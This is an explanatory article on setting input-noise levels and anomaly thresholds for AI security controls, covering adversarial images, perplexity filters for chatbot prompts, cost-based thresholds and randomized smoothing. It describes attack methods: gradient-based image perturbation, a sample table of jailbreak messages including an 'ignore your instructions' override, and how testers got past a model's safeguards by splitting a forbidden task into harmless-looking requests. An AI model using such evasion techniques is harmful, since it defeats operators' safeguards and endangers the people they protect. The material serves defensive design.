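# Tuning security controls for AI systems: input noise and anomaly-detection thresholds in simulation and production

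## Input noise, anomaly thresholds and what their settings trade off

A security control prevents, detects or limits attacks on a system. Many attacks on AI systems arrive through the same channel as legitimate inputs, for example as a photograph uploaded to an image classifier or a message typed to a chatbot. Two controls act on inputs as they enter. Input noise makes small random changes to each input before the model processes it, to disrupt attacks that depend on exact values. Anomaly detection scores how unusual each input looks, and the system acts when the score passes a threshold, for example by blocking the input or sending it to a human reviewer.

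Someone has to choose how much noise to add to inputs and where to set the anomaly threshold. A stronger setting usually stops more attacks but also does more harm to legitimate users. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, covers both controls in its AI Exchange, a public guide to threats against AI systems. They appear in *Input threats* as "input distortion" and "anomalous input handling".

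### Noise against an altered picture

Take a classifier that assigns a label to a photograph. An attacker wants a wrong label and wants nobody to notice that the picture has changed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a fast recipe for this. It starts from the cost function J, which measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The gradient of J with respect to the picture gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small nudge makes the answer worse. The attacker moves every value by the same tiny amount ε in its bad direction:

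x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original picture, y its correct label and θ the classifier's parameters. In the best-known example, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a classifier labels a panda a gibbon after a change that a person cannot see. The problem has persisted through several generations of models. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) misled commercial vision-language models with subtly altered images, using only techniques that researchers had known for years.

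The defender adds a random number to each pixel value, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. The standard deviation of that distribution, σ, is the noise level. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, about two thirds of the values shift by less than 0.1. Setting σ to 0 turns the control off, while a very large σ obscures the image so much that the model's label is useless.

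A classifier can tolerate visible random noise yet fail on a much smaller, invisible change made by an attacker, because the attacker's change is coordinated across pixels. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that neural networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. If each of n pixel values matters equally, changes that all push towards the wrong answer have a total effect proportional to n, whereas random changes mostly cancel and their total effect grows only with √n. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so a coordinated change has roughly 390 times the effect of a random change of the same size per pixel.

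Noise can undo an attack to the extent that the wrong answer depends on the exact values the attacker picked, because a random step away from those values then lands where the classifier gives the right answer again. It would not undo an attack on a perfectly linear classifier, where the noise averages to zero and leaves the shift the attacker caused unchanged. Noise also helps less against an attacker who makes a larger change or searches for one that still works when noise is added.

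Two measurements describe what a given σ does. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve their goal, and the defender wants it to fall. Accuracy on unaltered pictures is what the defender risks losing, since the noise falls on everybody's pictures. This second loss is easy to overlook. When the noise turns a legitimate picture into a wrong label, no alarm sounds and no user receives a notice. The answer is simply wrong. (Some noise-based classifiers also come with a mathematical guarantee, the certified radius: the size of input change within which the classifier provably keeps its answer.)

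Input noise is separate from two other uses of noise in AI security. Developers can add noise to training examples so that the model learns to give the correct answer over a wider region around each one. OWASP lists this among the ways to build a model that resists altered inputs. Operators can also add noise to a model's outputs, for instance to the confidence figures that accompany its answers. OWASP recommends hiding or coarsening those figures because an attacker who can read them precisely can use them to guide a search for a working attack. The σ of input noise sets only how much noise is added to an input before it reaches the model. An operator can change it without retraining, though a model that was not trained on noisy images may handle them poorly.

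### A score for a manipulative prompt

The second example is a shop's chatbot that answers questions about orders and refunds. A visitor types a message meant to make it do something its operator forbids, such as reveal another customer's address. Security practitioners call this prompt injection, or a jailbreak when the aim is to get past the model's safety training. OWASP's examples include a delivery company's chatbot that users provoked into using offensive language and a car dealer's chatbot that made statements that might be legally binding.

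An anomaly detector for this chatbot needs an anomaly score, a number that says how unusual or suspicious it finds an input. One simple score for text is perplexity. A language model reads the message one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability for each token in view of those before it. For a message of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens) )

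If the model gives every token in a prompt a probability of one in twenty, the prompt's perplexity is 20; at one in a thousand, it is 1,000. Gibberish scores higher than plain sentences, so perplexity is useful against one family of attacks, in which a program attaches an optimised string of near-meaningless characters to a request. A perplexity filter computes the score and flags any prompt above a chosen value (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026, *Breaking the Assumptions*).

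Pictures need different anomaly scores. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the probability that a classifier gives its top answer. A low probability suggests an unfamiliar kind of picture, so one minus the probability can serve as an anomaly score. OWASP also suggests comparing an input with the training data directly and treating a large distance as a warning.

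However the score is produced, the setting is the threshold, which is the score above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold makes the control stronger because more inputs exceed it, whereas input noise becomes a stronger control as σ increases.

### Moving the threshold

Fifteen messages to the shop's chatbot, ten from customers and five from attackers, show what a threshold does. Their anomaly scores are invented and run from 0 (entirely ordinary) to 100.

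| Score | Message | Sender |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | Refund request followed by a machine-made string of symbols | Attacker |
| 83 | Forbidden instruction in an encoded form | Attacker |
| 74 | Pasted list of serial numbers | Customer |
| 62 | "Ignore your instructions", in a mixture of alphabets | Attacker |
| 58 | Pasted error log from the shop's app | Customer |
| 46 | Question that switches between two languages | Customer |
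| 35 | Complaint full of typing errors | Customer |
| 32 | Role-play in which the chatbot has no rules | Attacker |
| 28 | Long story about a late wedding present | Customer |
| 21 | Question about a discontinued product | Customer |
| 12 | Request to change a delivery address | Customer |
| 11 | Polite message from a supposed employee who wants a customer's address | Attacker |
| 9 | Question about a refund | Customer |
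| 7 | Question about a delivery date | Customer |
| 4 | Question about opening hours | Customer |

Two rates summarise what happens at any threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags; other names for it are true-positive rate and recall. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. In symbols,

detection rate = TP / (TP + FN)

false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

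where TP counts flagged attacks, FN missed attacks, FP flagged legitimate inputs and TN legitimate inputs that pass. Each threshold gives one pair of rates, and that pair is the operating point.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Detection rate | Customers flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 60 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 40 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
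| 30 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 7 of 10 | 70% |

Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, but the two rates rise unevenly. Going from 80 to 60 catches one more attack and stops one more customer. Going from 60 to 40 catches no more attacks and stops two more customers, so no operator with these figures would choose 40 over 60. Catching the last attack, the polite one, stops the most additional customers, because the shop must go from 30 to 10 and flag three more. At 10, it stops most of its legitimate traffic.

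The table has so few messages that each customer changes the false-positive rate by ten percentage points, and a real test needs far more. The two rates also don't account for how common attacks are. Attacks make up a third of the messages in the table but a much smaller share (the base rate) of most real traffic, where even a small false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

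The literature does not use the word "positive" consistently. In security work it normally means a flagged attack, but *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) uses it for a normal picture. The paper's main measure is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which in the terms used here is the share of abnormal pictures the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. A reported figure of 30% would mean a detection rate of 70%.

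Researchers often want to rate a detector with one number that doesn't depend on a chosen threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random legitimate input. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that a detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%.

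The five attacks and ten customer messages form 50 pairs. The two highest-scoring attacks score above all ten customer messages, the third above nine, the role-play attack above six and the polite attack above three. The attack therefore scores higher in 38 of the 50 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.76.

Suppose a second detector gives the customers the same scores but gives the five attacks 40, 42, 50, 52 and 55. Two of these attacks score higher than seven customers and three score higher than eight. That is again 38 of the 50 attack-customer pairs, so the two detectors have the same AUROC. At a threshold of 60, where each flags one customer in ten, the first catches three attacks and the second catches none. If the shop can tolerate flagging three customers in ten, the second detector is better. At a threshold of 38 it catches all five attacks, while the first still catches only three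 at the same false-positive rate.

So an operator cannot infer from AUROC how a detector will perform at the threshold in use. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read signals from inside a language model. They found that for some kinds of attack, AUROC was above 0.9 but the detector caught very few attacks at the chosen threshold. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a stated low false-positive rate and keeping AUROC as a secondary figure.

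### What OWASP advises

OWASP describes input distortion as slightly modifying the input in a way that should make an attack fail while keeping "sufficient model correctness". Methods include random noise, smoothing and JPEG compression. The entry gives no figure for how much distortion to apply, which is reasonable because the level of correctness needed depends on whether the model is used in, for example, a photo album or a car.

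According to the entry, the control can make the model less accurate for everyone because it distorts every input. To avoid this, the system can run the model on both the original input and a distorted copy, and treat a strong disagreement between the two answers as a sign of attack. When the answers agree, the system uses the one for the original input. Another variant applies randomly selected transformations with random parameters, but this may reduce accuracy on normal data so much that the developer has to retrain the model with the transformations in place.

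OWASP also claims that random distortion hinders attackers who compute gradients, as in the recipe above, because the input changes on every attempt. It acknowledges that attackers have ways around this, and that those who work only from a system's inputs and outputs don't need gradients. Distortion can also weaken hidden triggers that an attacker has planted through the training data. Light compression may remove a faint, fine-grained trigger, but a visible patch requires stronger or more varied changes.

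The advice is more specific about how to set anomalous input handling, which looks for input that is invalid or differs significantly from the training data, "without knowledge on what malicious input looks like". According to OWASP, whether the control is worth having depends on its detection rate weighed against the effort, the slowdown and the number of false positives, which only a representative test can establish. The resulting rule is to run the detector on normal use and set the threshold where the false-positive rate is still acceptable.

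Under this rule, the operator of the shop's chatbot first sets a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate it is willing to accept. If the budget is one customer in ten, the operator looks only at the ten customer scores and finds that a threshold of 60 meets it. The rule is convenient because it requires no attack data, and a defender nearly always has plenty of legitimate traffic but seldom has a fair sample of the attacks to come. However, the budget only controls how many customers the shop will inconvenience. It doesn't set the detection rate, which is 60% in the table and zero for the second detector. An operator who uses only this rule therefore doesn't know what share of attacks the control will catch.

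The "acceptable" false-positive rate depends partly on what happens when an input is flagged. OWASP lists responses ranging from ignoring the input or raising an alert to stopping the model from answering. If a customer pastes an error log and the flag only adds a line to a security log, the customer is unaffected, though someone may have to read that line. The same 10% rate is harder to defend when each false positive leaves a customer's question unanswered. OWASP notes that false positives can hinder users, security staff or both.

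Other guidance is less specific about how to set the threshold. *Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, tells operators to detect anomalies automatically and block potentially malicious traffic. Its companion guide, *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, places runtime anomaly detection in the deployment and operation phases, and input validation in every phase from design onwards. Operators need a threshold to decide what counts as "potentially malicious", and OWASP's rule at least gives them a way to find one.

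### Unusual inputs and malicious ones

Operators use anomaly thresholds to detect attacks, but a threshold only sorts inputs by how unusual they are. OWASP warns that not all anomalous input is malicious and that some malicious input is not anomalous.

OWASP's example of a self-driving car illustrates the first half of the warning. If the car's training data covers vehicles, pedestrians, cats and dogs, a horse in the road or a newly released car model is an anomaly, but not an attack. The same is true of the serial numbers and the error log in the chatbot table. Customers who write in two languages or make many typing errors get these false positives far more often than customers who ask about opening hours.

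The second half is more damaging, because attackers choose what their inputs look like. OWASP says anomaly detection is often ineffective against evasion attacks, which use inputs crafted to make a model do its task wrongly, because these inputs are designed to resemble normal ones. It makes an exception for some visible alterations, such as an adversarial patch, a small printed sticker that confuses a vision system.

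In tests by Goodfellow and his colleagues, one network misclassified 89.4% of the images they had altered to mislead it, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A detector that treats low confidence as the sign of an anomaly would have given these images an average anomaly score of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, rating them as ordinary.

Attackers have the same opportunity with text. Perplexity measures fluency, and role-plays and polite false claims are fluent. Pratap and colleagues found that these manipulative prompts scored as normal text, so a perplexity filter let them through. Tehabsim and colleagues found perplexity useful against some attacks with strange suffixes but less useful against fluent ones, and they suggest using it alongside other signals.

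No choice of threshold fixes this. In the table, the polite message scores 11, between a request to change an address and a question about a refund, so any threshold low enough to catch it also flags most of the customers. A different score could help. A message with ordinary wording may still produce unusual activity inside the model, which is the idea behind the detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. OWASP also has a separate entry for detectors that look for signs of an attack in a single input, including networks trained on examples of attacks. These detectors measure how suspicious an input is more directly than a score based on how unusual it is, but OWASP cautions that attackers can craft inputs that fool the detector and the main model together. These detectors also produce a score, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

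## Setting a control for the level of risk

Under OWASP's rule, an operator sets a threshold by how many legitimate users they are willing to inconvenience. The rule doesn't account for how common attacks are or how much damage each one does, so a recipe app and a bank with the same tolerance for false alarms would choose the same false-positive rate. In the OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, one of the first questions about a new AI product is what can go wrong and whom it could harm. An operator can turn the answer into a setting either by estimating the harm from each kind of mistake and choosing the setting with the lowest expected harm, or by setting a limit on false positives and catching as many attacks as possible within it.

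### The cost rule

Suppose a detector gives each input a probability p of being an attack. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a legitimate input and C_FN the cost of letting an attack through, and suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging the input is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) · C_FP. Letting it through has an expected cost of p · C_FN. Flagging is cheaper when

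(1 − p) · C_FP < p · C_FN

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out this rule for classifiers in general. If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the system should flag anything more likely than not to be an attack. As misses become more harmful, the cut-off falls, and it can be right to flag an input that is probably harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely genuine.

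Correct decisions usually have costs too. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, therefore subtract the cost of the right decision from the cost of the wrong one. If a caught attack still takes an hour of staff time, C_FN is the damage from a missed attack minus the cost of that hour. Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from inconsistent baselines. The shop in the chatbot example could count a lost sale as a cost of blocking a customer or as a forgone gain from answering, but counting it as both would include the same money twice.

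Most detectors produce a score s and not a probability. Bayes' theorem connects the two, and the rule becomes: flag when

P(s | attack) / P(s | legitimate) > (C_FP / C_FN) · (1 − π) / π

where π is the base rate. The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio. It says how many times more often attacks produce this score than legitimate inputs do.

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and one input in 10,000 is an attack, the right-hand side is 1/1,000 × 9,999, or about 10. Flagging is therefore worthwhile once the evidence favours an attack by about 10 to 1. Given the base rate, an input at that cut-off has a 1 in 1,001 probability of being an attack. An input that only just qualifies is harmless about 999 times in 1,000, but flagging it still does less damage on average than letting it through.

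A detector's probabilities can be misleading when attacks are rarer in production than in its training data. Real attacks are scarce, so developers often train detectors on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs. If such a detector gives an input a 90% probability of attack, the odds of attack are 9 to 1 only when attacks and legitimate inputs are equally common. In traffic with one attack in 10,000 inputs, the true probability is about 0.09%, just under the cut-off, so the system should let the input through. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction, which assumes that attacks and legitimate inputs each still look as they did in training and only their proportions have changed.

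Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and costs are interchangeable: doubling the share of attacks has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. An operator therefore needs only one number to describe the risk,

K = (C_FN / C_FP) · π / (1 − π)

K is the loss that attacks would cause per legitimate input if the control were off, measured in false alarms. In the example, K is about 0.1. With the control on, the loss per legitimate input is K times the share of attacks missed, plus the false-positive rate. Which of the four thresholds worth considering is best for the shop's chatbot depends on K.

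| Threshold | Cost per customer message | K = 0.1 | K = 1 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.6K | **0.06** | 0.6 | 6 |
| 60 | 0.4K + 0.1 | 0.14 | **0.5** | 4.1 |
| 30 | 0.2K + 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | **0.7** |

A threshold of 80 is best when K is below 0.5, and 60 is best when K is between 0.5 and 1.5. Above 1.5, the best threshold is 10, which flags seven customers in ten. Flagging that many is a sign that the shop needs a better detector or shouldn't run this chatbot at all.

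The same number, K, can be used to set the level of input noise. The loss per legitimate input is K times the attack success rate, plus the share of legitimate inputs that the noise turns into wrong answers. At K = 0.1, adding more noise is worthwhile only if it lowers the attack success rate by more than ten percentage points for every point of accuracy lost.

### A fixed budget

The second method does not use costs. If the operator knew the likelihood ratio of every input, the best way to use a false-positive budget would be to flag the inputs with the highest ratios until the budget ran out. This result is the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Real detectors only approximate the ranking by likelihood ratio.

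Both methods flag inputs in the same order and differ only in where they stop. The cost rule stops when one more flag would cost more than it saves, so its false-positive rate rises and falls with the risk. Under a budget, the false-positive rate stays the same even if attacks become a hundred times more common.

A budget is easier to explain to the people who have to work within it. A support team can say how many customer complaints it can handle in a day, but it may not know what a leaked address costs. However, a budget set as a small percentage can still affect many people, especially when attacks are rare.

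### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a system receives one million requests, of which 100 are attacks, and its detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 90 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate requests, so only about one alert in 112 is real. Catching every attack would add ten real alerts. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, and nearly half of all alerts would be real.

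People tend to overlook this because they judge a detector by its error rates and forget how rare its target is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson showed how it affects systems that watch computer networks for break-ins. He imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would have to limit false alarms to about one event in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms would be real.

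Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests. The anomaly detectors he reviewed all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Some detectors that looked for known attacks came close to the requirement, but he doubted that the tests showed how they would perform in the field. His results are too old to be evidence about current detectors, but the calculation behind the requirement still applies.

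The cost rule seems to lead to a different conclusion. If one missed attack is as harmful as 1,000 false alarms, catching 90 attacks in the million-request example prevents as much harm as 90,000 false alarms would cause, and produces only 9,999. The alerts are then well worth having, even though 99% of them are false.

The disagreement comes from what happens after the alert. Axelsson assumed that one security officer, who also has other duties, reads the alarms. At three minutes each, the 10,089 alerts in the example would take about 500 hours. He assumed an officer could tolerate at most 50% false alarms. Based on research on control rooms in power stations and paper mills, he thought even this limit was probably too high, because most operators would have stopped trusting the alarm by then. If staff properly check only one alert in 20, a detection rate of 90% falls to 4.5% in practice.

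C_FP isn't constant when people have to read the alarms. Each extra false alarm makes staff a little less likely to act on a real one, so a calculation that treats C_FP as fixed will set the threshold too low. Automatic blocking avoids this fatigue, but it directly blocks 9,999 legitimate users.

### Log, review, restrict or block

Much of this difficulty comes from having only two options, but a system can also use intermediate responses. It can keep a detailed log of a suspicious conversation, send it to a reviewer, or restrict the chatbot so that it still answers questions but can't open customer accounts. The cost rule gives a separate threshold for each response.

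The harm figures below are invented. The unit is one wrongly blocked customer, and an unhindered attack counts as 1,000, as before. The last column assumes that one in 10,000 messages is an attack.

| Response | Cost if the sender is a customer | Cost if the sender is an attacker | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 1,000 | none |
| Log | 0.01 | 900 | 1 to 1 |
| Review | 0.1 | 600 | 3 to 1 |
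| Restrict | 0.3 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Block | 1 | 0 | 35 to 1 |

Each threshold compares a response with the next milder one. Going from restricting to blocking adds 0.7 to the loss if the sender is a customer and reduces it by 200 if the sender is an attacker. Blocking is therefore the better choice when the odds of attack exceed 0.7/200, which takes evidence of about 35 to 1. When blocking was the only option, 10 to 1 was enough. Restricting the chatbot already prevents most of the damage, so blocking adds less protection and the shop can reserve it for clearer cases.

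Responding in stages also helps with rare attacks. Suppose the detector in the million-request example passes whatever it flags to a second detector with the same error rates, instead of raising an alert. The second detector receives 90 attacks among about 10,000 requests, so attacks are roughly 90 times as common as in the original traffic. If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second flags 81 of the attacks and about 100 legitimate requests. Almost half the alerts are then real, but the second detector misses nine attacks that the first one caught. In practice, two detectors often misclassify the same inputs, so the gain would be smaller.

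Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a sequence of this kind against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity on all traffic and escalates conversations that look related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines those conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. On most interfaces, blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A user with a harmless question still gets an answer, though from a model less skilled in this area, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the request were refused.

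Another option is to wait for more evidence about the same user. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that hackers are so rare that a user who triggers an intrusion signal may still be more likely to be a normal user than a hacker. Acting on every signal is expensive, and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes policies based on waiting time. Waiting suits attacks that take many steps, but it is a poor defence when a single chatbot answer can cause the harm.

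### Different settings for different users and tasks

A single threshold for everybody treats everybody as equally risky. Elkan's example of card payments shows how much differences in risk can matter. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one gains the bank $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a payment of x dollars earns 2% of x if it is genuine and loses all of x if it is fraudulent. Under the cost rule, the bank should refuse a $10 payment when the probability of fraud exceeds about 40%, and a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%.

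Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the two models in Anthropic's system card, are a current example of settings that differ by user. Released in September 2026, they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these blocks for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Life scientists can apply through a verification programme, and at release Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme for cybersecurity.

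Vetting changes two numbers in the cost rule. Attackers should be rarer among vetted users, and a false alarm does more harm when it interrupts a professional's daily work. Suppose vetting cuts the share of attacks from one in 10,000 inputs to one in a million, and a wrong block does ten times as much harm as before. The evidence needed to justify a block then rises from 10:1 to about 10,000:1. Hardly any block would be worthwhile, which is roughly the argument for lifting some safeguards entirely instead of raising their thresholds.

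The argument for a relaxed setting depends on how reliable the vetting is. Axelsson's list of typical intruders includes outsiders with a stolen password and insiders who abuse their privileges. Both would pass as vetted users, and the relaxed setting makes vetted users' accounts more valuable to steal.

Settings can also differ by task. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the human-readable code is missing. Anthropic's reason is that attackers search compiled programs more often than defenders do. This difference in base rates lets the company treat two technically similar requests differently without knowing anything about the sender. Anthropic accepts that the block will also stop some people with innocent purposes.

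Anthropic offers a third route through Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all its enterprise customers. Claude Security scans a customer's code and suggests fixes for a person to review. The customer benefits from the stronger model for one defensive task without direct access to it.

### Costs and attack rates that nobody knows

The cost rule requires a base rate and a cost for each mistake, and an operator may have neither. The base rate is hard to estimate because missed attacks produce no alerts to count. Checking a random sample by hand helps only a little, because someone would have to read about 30,000 messages and find no attacks to be 95% confident that fewer than one message in 10,000 is an attack. Axelsson called the probabilities in his own example "subjective". The cost of a rare catastrophe is even harder to estimate, since there is no series of past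 cases to average. A critic can fairly object that the resulting threshold looks exact even though it is calculated from guesses.

A shop can set a false-positive budget without such an estimate, but the budget still implies a view of the costs. If the shop accepts 10% false positives, it chooses a threshold of 60, which minimizes the expected cost only when K is between 0.5 and 1.5. With one attack in 10,000 messages, the shop is acting as if a missed attack cost as much as 5,000 to 15,000 false alarms. If the manager finds that range absurd, the budget is wrong. This check is useful because people often find it easier to reject a cost estimate than to come up with one.

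An operator can also test how much the setting depends on the guess. In the worked example, K is about 0.1 and the best threshold stays at 80 until K reaches 0.5. The shop could therefore have underestimated the cost of a miss, or the share of attacks, by a factor of almost five and still have chosen the best threshold. For ordinary harms, I expect a rough estimate to be enough for many operators.

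That changes when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

Suppose a miss might be as bad as 1,000 false alarms or as bad as a million. K then ranges from 0.1 to 100, and the best threshold could be 80, 60 or 10. If the shop gives the higher figure a 10% chance, a miss is on average as bad as about 100,000 false alarms, K is about 10, and the shop would flag seven customers in ten under the rule. But averaging doesn't settle the matter, because nearly all of that result comes from the 10% guess. The objection therefore holds for catastrophic misuse, because the setting rests on a judgement about the catastrophe that the analysis can reveal but can't supply.

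Anthropic faced this choice with biology when it launched Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, in June 2026. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions at launch because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It knew that most of the people affected would be legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It didn't quantify either cost. The cost rule leads to the same decision when C_FN is very large and the detector can't yet distinguish students from weapons developers.

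In August the company rewrote the rules that define what its classifier should catch and retrained it. In its own tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%, but professional work in fields such as virology stayed blocked. When the harm from a detector's errors is unknown, improving the detector is often the most useful response. If attacks and legitimate inputs get clearly different scores, a wide range of estimates of that harm leads to nearly the same threshold.

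Operators can also rank harms that they can't price. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes to rate each way around a model's safeguards by how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. The first criterion matters most for C_FN, because blocking an answer prevents little damage if a freely available model gives the same one.

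The same announcement shows that a miss can harm the operator far more than it harms any victim. In June, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval on 26 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic maintains that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but it still trained a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and, as a result, flags more harmless coding requests. Counting only direct damage would have set C_FN far too low for the operator's own purposes, but an operator that considers only its own losses may ignore harm to outsiders.

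### When attackers respond to the threshold

The cost rule treats the base rate as given. Attackers can change it, because they decide whether an attack is worth trying. Suppose an attacker gains G from a successful attack and loses L when the system flags it, for example because the operator closes the account. With a detection rate of d, attacking pays when

(1 − d) · G > d · L, or d < G / (G + L)

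This is the cost rule from the attacker's point of view. If G and L are equal, attackers gain on average only while the system catches fewer than half of their attacks.

At a threshold of 80, the shop's chatbot catches 40% of attacks, so attacking is worthwhile. At 60 it catches 60%, and attackers who know this give up. But the shop is now flagging one customer in ten to stop attacks that no longer happen. Under the cost rule, the shop should then return to 80, but when it does, the attacks resume. No threshold is stable if the shop keeps adjusting to the latest attack rate.

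In game theory, a combination of choices is stable if neither side can do better by changing only its own. If a miss does as much harm as 1,000 false alarms, and there are enough would-be attackers to send one message in 500, the shop's stable choice is to switch at random between thresholds of 80 and 60, which catches half of all attacks on average. Attackers then send about one message in 2,000, so K is 0.5 and both thresholds do the shop equal harm. Per 10,000 customer messages, that harm equals 3,000 false alarms.

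The shop can do better by committing to a policy. If it keeps the threshold at 60 even after the attacks stop, it has only 1,000 false alarms. It can also apply the threshold of 60 to a random 51% of messages and 80 to the rest, which catches just over half of any attacks and produces about 510 false alarms. Either policy depends on attackers knowing the detection rate and believing that the shop will keep to it. The shop must also resist loosening the control after a quiet month, since the lack of attacks may mean that the control is working rather than that it is too strict.

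Detection doesn't deter attackers who lose nothing when caught. If attackers can open new accounts for free, L is close to zero and attacking is worthwhile at almost any detection rate. An attacker who makes 22 independent attempts against a detector that catches 90% of attempts has about a 90% chance of getting at least one through. Closing accounts, limiting attempts and checking identities all raise L, and they can deter attackers without flagging more customers' messages.

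Attackers can also exploit the people who respond to alarms and the way evidence reaches the threshold. Axelsson cites old advice about burglar alarms, which is to break in during normal operating hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. If a threshold judges each request separately, an attacker can try to get past it by dividing a task among several requests. Outside testers trying to get past Fable 5.1's safeguards came closest by splitting a forbidden task into requests that each looked harmless, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

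## How much noise to add to images and other numerical inputs

Adding noise to a picture once makes an attack less reliable, but the defender can't tell by how much. In randomized smoothing, a classifier labels many noisy copies of the picture, and the most common label becomes the prediction. The margin of the vote gives a certified radius around the picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large that radius is, improving on smaller radii proved earlier. Their formula lets an operator partly calculate the noise level σ instead of guessing it.

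### Voting over noisy copies

The method needs an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and three settings: the noise level σ, the number of copies n, and an error allowance α, usually 0.1%. To label a picture, the system

1. makes n copies and adds fresh, normally distributed noise at level σ to each;
2. runs every copy through the base classifier and counts the labels;
3. returns the most common label if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be luck, and otherwise abstains.

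With 100 copies, an allowance of 0.1% and only two labels in the running, the winner needs at least 67 votes.

The error allowance limits the chance that the system returns a label other than the most common one across an unlimited number of noisy copies. That label can still be wrong. If the base classifier labels most noisy pictures of a husky as "wolf", using more copies only makes the system more likely to return "wolf".

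### The certified radius

The guarantee of Cohen and colleagues is that no change to the picture shorter than R alters the winning label, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here p_A is the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B is the same probability for the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice the system estimates a cautious lower limit for p_A from the votes, uses it as p_A, and assigns the remaining probability to the runner-up. Then p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A).

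The length of a change is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. If values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 could move a single value across its whole range, or 100 values by 0.1 each.

The radius also applies when measured from the altered picture, which matters because an operator never sees the original. If the picture that arrives has a certified radius of 0.6 and the attacker changed it by less than 0.6, the original would have received the same label.

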